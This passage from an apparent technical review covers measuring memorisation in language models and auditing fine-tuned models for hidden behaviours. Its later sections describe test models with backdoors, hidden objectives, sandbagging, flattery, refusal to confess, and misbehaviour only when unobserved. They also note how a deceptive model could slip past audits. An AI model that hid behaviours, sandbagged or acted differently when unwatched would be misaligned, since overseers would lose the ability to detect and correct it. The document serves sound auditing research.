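The third column converts each threshold into the perplexity of the suffix. Ten-token continuations of new text are so often predictable that a passage from the training data stands out only if the model is almost certain of its suffix. A 50-token suffix can have a much higher perplexity and still be better evidence of memorisation. The longer suffixes therefore reveal more memorisation, although the model reproduces far fewer of them exactly. Subtracting the 0.1% expected by chance gives the paper's "calibrated memorisation rate", which is 1.06% for 10 tokens and 2.64% for 50.

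### Whole books

A copyright dispute usually concerns one book rather than a sample of passages, so Cooper and colleagues use a census, which scores every part of the book. They moved a window of 50 prefix tokens and 50 suffix tokens through each of four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, then did the same with a book that the same author published after the model's training data ended.

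The threshold for the earlier book was the highest score of any window in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten. Coverage is the share of the earlier book's characters that fall inside at least one suffix scoring above that threshold.

| Book in the training data | Later book | Threshold | Equivalent perplexity | Coverage | Coverage at 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
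| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 2.6 | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 3.5 | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 3.0 | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | 3.0 | almost none | – |

Only one window of *Killer Instinct* exceeded its threshold, although the book was in the training data. For the other three books, most of the coverage remains even when the threshold is 100,000 times higher, so it does not depend on passages that barely exceed the original threshold.

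The census has no certified false positive rate, because neighbouring windows share most of their text and so are not independent, and because the threshold is the highest score in one later book. A different later book might have given a different threshold. The threshold also varies by model. For *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it was 10⁻²⁴ with the 70-billion-parameter model and 10⁻³⁶ with the 8-billion-parameter one, so a fixed cutoff from one study could be badly wrong in another.

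Coverage can include boilerplate because the researchers removed reused text only from the later books. A copyright notice or a famous quotation in an earlier book would count towards its coverage. Such text could hardly account for two-thirds of a novel, but it could matter for a book with very low coverage.

### Memorised but too improbable to extract

A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ can be good evidence of memorisation, yet nobody will ever see the model write it by sampling. If the model produces a suffix with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

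$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a small probability *p* of success, it takes about 3/*p* attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. When *p* is 10⁻²¹, that is 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

Cooper and colleagues therefore call text "extractable memorisation" only if it scores above the threshold and the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, a suffix needs a probability of about 0.00003, which for 50 tokens is a perplexity of 1.23. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable by this standard, compared with the 68.5% that counts as memorised. Allowing up to five token edits raises the extractable share to 18.7%.

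Beam search can also extract text from a model. It keeps many promising continuations at once and extends the best of them. Using about as much compute as 20 random samples, it recovered another 1.8% of the book word for word, text that random sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts.

The distinction affects what a low score means. A privacy investigator checking whether users could see a phone number needs the stricter standard, but an auditor checking whether the model learned from a book can use the weaker one.

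### Licences and quotations among the controls

The test depends on the controls being non-members, and a recent date does not guarantee this. A software file written in 2024 may open with the MIT licence, and a new novel may quote older work, as *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and *The Hunger Games*. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as a member if the training data contains a close enough copy, so these quotations are members even though the book as a whole is not.

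Contaminated controls raise the threshold and hide memorised text. Twelve of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls turned out to contain older text, and ten of those were at the top of the ranking. At a false positive rate of 0.02%, the strictest the controls allowed, removing the twelve raised the calibrated memorisation rate for 50-token suffixes from 0.44% to 3.06%.

The researchers describe contamination from quotations and reused text, but licences would have the same effect. Suppose that five of the 99 controls in the earlier example were pages containing a licence, each with a score of 0.98. The threshold would rise from 0.0004 to 0.98, and the contact details, at 0.3, would no longer pass. Removing the five pages would leave 94 controls and a threshold of 0.001, so the contact details would pass easily.

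With those pages removed, however, any licence among the candidates would also pass. That is right for an auditor asking whether the text was in the training data, but a privacy investigator would still need to count copies. Leaving the licences among the controls is a poor way to filter them out, because it can also exclude the rare text the investigator is looking for.

An investigator also cannot find an unseen MIT licence to serve as a fair control. Cooper and colleagues discuss a similar problem with the Sherlock Holmes stories, since Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another. They suggest comparing the stories with other mysteries or general English prose and stating clearly that the match is loose. For a licence, the closest match might be newly written legal terms, though lawyers also copy much of their wording from older documents.

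Cleaning the controls can introduce errors. The researchers looked for reused text among the highest-scoring controls, and removing those can only lower the threshold or leave it unchanged. If a checker mistakes a common phrase for a quotation and removes it, text that is merely predictable will start to be counted as memorised. For the books, an AI model searched the web for sources and a person verified every passage before removing it. Cleaning is impossible with very short suffixes because nearly any one- or two-token continuation already occurs somewhere in older text.

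Earlier studies often ran controls without using them to set a threshold. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes these controls as a best-effort check: text from outside the training data should produce no sign of extraction. The conformal test instead allows for some of this text scoring highly and measures how much of it does.

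### Can a model complete text it never saw?

Two studies from 2025 argue that completing a text is weak evidence that a model memorised it. In the first, *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, researchers deleted every exact copy of certain passages from the training data and retrained the models, which still completed up to 40% of those passages. When the researchers removed any stretch of training text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%. The passages the models could still complete also changed, from famous quotations to patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

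Boilerplate is especially likely to remain after exact copies are deleted. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) set up the exact-copy version of the experiment with OLMo 2 1B and found that many of the passages it had memorised were licences. One began with a copyright notice dated 2013, and deleting exact copies of that notice would leave the same notice with any other year.

In the second study, Morris and colleagues trained models on web text after removing exact duplicates, then tested whether each model could complete passages from its training data and 10,000 unseen ones. As the training set grew, the success rate on training passages fell until it almost equalled the rate on unseen passages. They concluded that when a training set is large enough and has no duplicates, every successful extraction comes from generalisation. They also argue that output alone can't prove memorisation, because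 a model can compute some answers without having memorised them.

Cooper and colleagues reply that neither study removed near-copies of training text from the passages it treated as unseen. A model that completes a slightly altered quotation from the US Constitution has probably memorised the Constitution. They add that a negative result for one way of prompting and scoring does not show whether a calibrated test that uses another would work.

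The reply is convincing for the 40% figure. The first study itself found near-copies of every passage it searched for. It also used passages that the original model had already completed, so 40% is not an estimate of how often a model completes ordinary unseen text. On Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B reproduced only one of 5,000 unseen 50-token suffixes, and that one contained older text.

The reply is weaker against the remaining 1% of completions, because deleting every five-token overlap removes most near-copies. The completions that remain are mainly predictable patterns, which would pass a test that used ordinary prose as controls, so the controls would have to include similar patterns.

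Morris and colleagues made a matched comparison between training passages and unseen ones from the same source. If the model completed both at equal rates, the conformal test would not support a claim of memorisation either. The remaining disagreement is over why the model could complete the unseen passages. Removing exact duplicates leaves near-copies in place, so the experiment cannot distinguish generalisation from memory of a similar text.

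The argument depends largely on what counts as a member. Counting near-copies is sensible for quotations and licences, but any fixed limit on the number of edits will miss some cases. For example, a limit of five edits in 50 tokens would exclude all the half-random copies that the first study used for fine-tuning, yet its models learned the text from them. Natural training data is unlikely to contain many such copies, though someone could add them deliberately to evade a search.

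A completion above a well-matched threshold is therefore good evidence that the model learned the wording during training, but it does not show which document the wording came from. In a copyright case about one licence holder's copy of a widely quoted text, the source could matter more than whether the model memorised the text.

### Testing a long list

The conformal guarantee applies to each passage separately, so in a long list with few memorised passages, false claims of memorisation can still outnumber correct ones.

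The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of passages tested. This limits the chance of making even one false claim, but it requires very small p-values and therefore very many controls. Cooper and colleagues calculate that with 5,000 controls, an investigator could test at most 250 passages while keeping the chance of any false claim at 5%. Keeping it at 0.1% for 5,000 passages would take about five million controls.

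Limiting the false share of the final list is easier. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of *m* candidates from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

The investigator then claims the first *k* candidates. α is the highest acceptable average share of claims that are false, not the false positive rate for each passage. With 99 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. If there are 1,000 candidates and α is 10%, the investigator will therefore claim either at least 100 candidates or none.

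In *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply this procedure to scores such as perplexity, zlib and Min-K%. They make it less cautious by estimating the share of candidates that are non-members. The p-values of non-members spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of members cluster near 0, so the number of p-values close to 1 can be used to estimate that share. The method then multiplies every p-value by the estimate. If half the candidates appear to be non-members, for example, it halves every p-value.

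On WikiMIA with Pythia-1.4B and a target of 5%, 4.94% of the claims were false, compared with 13.11% for an earlier method. Keeping the error rate low meant missing most members, however. The table gives the share of members found for GPT-NeoX-20B:

| Highest acceptable false share | Perplexity | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.65% | 5.90% |
| 20% | 10.88% | 28.67% |
| 30% | 30.61% | 53.31% |

Without the adjustment, perplexity found only 0.46% of members at the 10% level. (The paper's text attributes the rise from 0.46% to 1.65% to Min-K%, but its table lists it under perplexity.)

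The mathematical guarantee holds only as the number of candidates grows without limit. It also assumes that the controls resemble the non-members on the list. This assumption is easy to meet on WikiMIA, because all its non-members are recent pages. A real list would probably contain older documents that happened not to be in the training data. If those are easier to predict than the recent controls, the share of false claims could be higher than stated.

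*Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (2026) helps benchmark builders with the reverse task of finding test questions that several models did not train on. It therefore limits the error of accepting a contaminated question as clean.

None of these procedures limits the amount of boilerplate on the list. A memorised licence counts as a correct identification, so a list with fewer than 5% false positives could still consist almost entirely of licences and page footers.

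## Finding what a fine-tuned model was taught

The conformal test starts with a passage that the investigator already suspects, but someone auditing a fine-tuned model may not have one. The model might repeat a false fact about baking, flatter its users, or misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. The auditor has the fine-tuned model and usually the original, but not the fine-tuning data, and doesn't know what kind of behaviour to look for. Comparing the two models can help narrow the search.

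Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, made this kind of comparison before the attack on GPT-2. They trained a small model on Reddit comments, then retrained it with messages from a newsgroup on Middle Eastern politics added. They then searched for the phrases whose probability had risen most between the two versions. When the search started from the word "Turkey", the second result was "Turkey searched an American plane", which occurred six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the Reddit comments. When they searched using only the updated model, the phrase was not among the top 10,000 results.

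### Perplexity differencing

Perplexity differencing, which a small team of independent researchers introduced in May 2026, adapts the GPT-2 attack to fine-tuned models. It has four steps:

1. Take about 10,000 three-token openings from general text, such as web pages or Python code.
2. Have the fine-tuned model continue each opening for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most probable token.
3. Calculate the perplexity of each completion under the fine-tuned model and under a reference model.
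4. Subtract the fine-tuned model's perplexity from the reference's, and read the completions with the largest differences.

The model can continue the opening as plain text or as the start of its reply to a user who has written "Tell me anything." Results vary with the format and the source of the openings, so the developers recommend looking through several lists. Openings from C4, the collection of web pages that Hayes and colleagues used, often worked well.

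Because the model always chooses its most probable token, nearly all its completions have low perplexity, and loops have some of the lowest. Ranking by the fine-tuned model's perplexity alone would therefore tend to put repeated phrases at the top. The difference depends mostly on how surprising the reference finds each completion. Here is an invented example:

| Completion | Fine-tuned model | Original model | Difference |
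|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrase | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.05 |
| Licence | 1.10 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| False claim about cakes | 1.50 | 9.00 | 7.50 |

The false claim comes last by perplexity and first by difference.

The tendency of raw perplexity differences to favour garbled text matters less here, because such text is rarely a model's most probable continuation.

### Why the original model is a good reference here

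Ustaomeroglu and colleagues warn that comparing a fine-tuned model with the original can make ordinary learning from the fine-tuning data look like memorisation. This helps an auditor, who wants to find whatever the model learned in fine-tuning, whether a sentence, an opinion or a style. Licences, link formats and loops mostly cancel out because the original model already predicts them well, but boilerplate that was new in the fine-tuning data remains.

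The developers also tried an unrelated reference model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, and it revealed the hidden behaviours nearly as often. Perplexities from models with different tokenisers aren't strictly comparable, but a model that has not learned a planted falsehood probably gives it a perplexity high enough to outweigh the error. However, an unrelated reference won't cancel out text that only the original model had memorised.

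### Results on 76 models

Researchers test auditing methods on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Perplexity differencing was tested by its developers on 76 of these, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some stated false facts, some had a hidden objective, and others had a backdoor, which is a behaviour meant to appear only after a trigger.

For the vast majority of models, some of the top 100 completions revealed the behaviour. If a backdoor made the model output a fixed sentence, that sentence typically ranked first and appeared many times, although none of the openings contained the trigger.

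The developers identified revealing completions by reading them, searching for keywords and using AI judges. Unlike a real auditor, they knew each model's behaviour and could choose the best combination of openings and format for each model's published count.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a more realistic test, in which the investigator doesn't know the behaviour. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models.

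In Sheshadri and colleagues' audits, an AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58.0% of the time with their best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text.

In a comment on Arcadia Alignment's *your model organisms might be fried* (2026), the method's developers reported that the agent's average success rate was 73% with a tool that returned the top completions from perplexity differencing. Both tools have the model continue pieces of text, but they choose those pieces differently, so the gain over 58.0% does not measure the effect of ranking alone.

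The developers report a nearly perfect success rate on the models trained on documents. Since these make up half the benchmark, the rate on models trained on conversations must be around 50%. Other tools also did worse on models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and more strongly trained not to confess, none of Sheshadri and colleagues' tools beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points.

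### Highly ranked text that was not in the data

The top completions sometimes include sentences copied from the fine-tuning data, but they can also show behaviour that was not in the data. Some of the 76 models were trained on a narrow set of bad examples and began to misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Examples of this wider misbehaviour were concentrated near the top of the ranking.

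Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found something similar with individual phrases. Their relative score takes the rise in each token's probability, divides it by the token's original probability, and adds up the results. These are some of the phrases their search found after they added the newsgroup messages:

| Phrase | Occurrences in the added messages | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Policy Research | 93 | 99.8 |
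| Troops surrounded village after | 12 | 44.5 |
| Partition of northern Israel | 0 | 27.6 |
| Arab governments invaded Turkey | 0 | 22.6 |
| Little resistance was offered | 12 | 22.2 |

Two phrases that never occurred scored higher than one that occurred 12 times. The model had learned what the newsgroup discussed and could combine the group's vocabulary into new phrases. "Center for Policy Research" scored highest. It is boilerplate from email signatures, but it was new to the model.

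A high rank shows that fine-tuning made a text more likely, but not that the text was in the fine-tuning data. When the developers also compared the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B with its base version, many of the top completions mentioned Chinese law, regulation or politics. This could reflect a few memorised documents or a general tendency to write about these topics, and the ranking cannot show which.

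### Behaviours that the ranking misses

Perplexity differencing can find only behaviours that appear in the text a fine-tuned model generates. It failed to detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) in models from the UK AI Security Institute, probably because the models were continuing random pieces of web text, not taking a test. For one of these models, the top completions instead showed a tendency to use double negatives, which its makers had added as a distraction.

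Another model assumed its user was female. None of its top 100 completions clearly showed this, and only a few in the top 200 did. The assumption might change only a word or two in a reply, and averaging over the whole reply hides such small changes. Suppose the fine-tuned model has a perplexity of 1.5 on a 100-token completion and gives one altered word a probability close to one. If the original model gives that word a probability of one in a thousand and the other tokens the same probabilities as the fine-tuned model, its perplexity is only about 1.6.

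A third model had learned to prefer cats by training on number sequences generated by another model that preferred them. Its completions mentioned cats about as rarely as usual, although the first completion in one list described Qwen as a model that reflects "the personality and interests of cats".

The developers suggest two extensions. If a distracting trait fills the top of the list, the auditor could change the system prompt so that the fine-tuned model shows the trait less or the original model shows it too. The auditor could also swap the models, generating text with the original and looking for completions to which the fine-tuned model assigns low probability. When the developers tried the swap on the AuditBench model that favours Russia, several of the top completions mentioned the United States.

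### Ranking single tokens

Diff Mining avoids the need for the model to write anything. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on ordinary web text and compare their logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities. For a token *v* after a context *x*, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{original}}(x)$$

At any one position, ranking tokens by this difference gives the same order as ranking them by the difference in log-probability. Diff Mining compares every token in the vocabulary, whereas perplexity uses only the probability of the token that comes next in the text. Diff Mining records the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, then lists the tokens it recorded most often.

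Ranking tokens by the relative increase in their probability can reveal changes too small to affect the model's output. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in ten million has become 100 times as likely, so it outranks one that rises from 0.1 to 0.5. For a cat-preferring model of the same kind, the top 20 tokens included "cats", "kitten" and "furry", but also fragments of program code, probably because large relative changes in tiny probabilities are often noise.

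In a harder test, Kocher and colleagues used a Llama model trained on 52 false claims about reward models, which score other models' answers during training. One claim was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The Llama model had also been trained to hide what it had learned. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the claims, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum".

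The 52 tokens the paper lists for web text still include generic ones, such as "for", "in", "to", "with" and single digits. The digits may not all be noise, since some of the false claims concerned decimal places and atomic numbers.

The choice of text also affects the results. With multilingual text, the list was full of colour words, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish. With maths problems, it included "odds" and "probability", which matched another claim. Diff Mining needs both models to have the same vocabulary, so it can't use an unrelated reference as easily as perplexity differencing can.

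### Changing what the model writes

Contrastive decoding uses the reference while the model is writing, rather than to rank the finished text. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, choose each token with the score

$$(1+\beta)\ln p_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\beta\ln p_{\text{original}}$$

With β = 1, the usual setting, a token's weight is its fine-tuned probability squared, divided by its original probability. Suppose both models give "the" a probability of 0.5, while fine-tuning has raised "vinegar" from 0.02 to 0.3. The weights are 0.5 for "the" and 4.5 for "vinegar", so if these are the only two candidates, the program chooses "vinegar" 90% of the time. To avoid nonsense, it considers only tokens whose fine-tuned probability is at least a tenth of the highest.

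The researchers generated 50 samples, starting from no text or a single word such as "The" or "In". They tested this method on 20 models, each fine-tuned on documents containing one of five sets of false facts. An AI model summarised the samples, and a separate run of the same model graded the summary from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 required at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms from the planted facts. The average grade was 4 or higher for 16 of the 20 models.

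They also measured what the comparison with the original model contributed, by setting β to 0 so that the text came from the fine-tuned model alone:

| Model | With the original model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 4.31 | 3.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.49 | 1.82 |

The reference made more difference for the larger model. Brzozowski and colleagues think this is because a large model's general knowledge hides more of what it learned in fine-tuning.

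Contrastive decoding also brings out boilerplate from the fine-tuning data. A fictional expert called Dr Elena Rodriguez appeared in the outputs for all five sets of facts, as a cake researcher in one and an archaeological chemist in another. The AI model that wrote the training documents had kept reusing her name. She appeared in 56% of the documents about drug approval and 48% of the corresponding outputs. But in the cake experiment she appeared in 0.5% of the documents and 49% of the outputs, so how often a name appears in the outputs is not a reliable guide to how often it appears in the data.

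*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a similar method, adversarial decoding, to expose tokens that are normally too improbable for the model to choose. The method can also work without the original model, by using a reference with a safety prompt.

### Why a covert model could be harder to audit

The developers of perplexity differencing see its success partly as a warning that the test models reveal their hidden behaviours too easily. A behaviour meant to stay hidden until a trigger appears should not show up in continuations of random web text, and they expect that a capable model trying to deceive its auditors would not reveal it this way. A method that does well on these test models could therefore create false confidence, and finding nothing would not show that a model is safe.

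Arcadia Alignment found the same kind of leakage without using a reference model. AuditBench models trained on documents had learned to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, made by Nexus Research. The team ran the smaller Qwen versions without the system prompt that mentions these names, and 15.2% of 18,584 completions still contained at least one of the names. In a sample of 300 such completions, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the model's hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact.

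How a model learns a behaviour can also affect how easy the behaviour is to detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have the same quirks by different methods, matching how often each quirk appeared. They then tried to identify the quirks from the models' internal activity. Quirks were often harder to find when the relevant examples had been mixed into a normal stage of training instead of added afterwards. They were also harder to find in models that had learned them from another model's output. A tool that describes a model's activity in words had a success rate of 16.3% on those models and 41.1% on models trained directly. The study did not test perplexity differencing, so it offers only indirect evidence that the method would do worse on more realistic models.

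Better-hidden behaviours exist, at least in the laboratory. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review their answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Writing the start of the model's reply or asking it to play another character revealed the behaviours no more often in these models than in control models without them. Kane and colleagues did not try perplexity differencing, but it also relies on a behaviour appearing without its trigger.

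Their own method fine-tunes each model further on examples of a suspected behaviour, updating only a small, random share of its trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour tends to learn it faster. They also tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a released model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Updating 5% of the parameters produced 64% as much of this behaviour as updating all of them. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the model was not known to do, the figure was zero. But the auditor has to guess the behaviour before running this test, whereas perplexity differencing can suggest what to test for.
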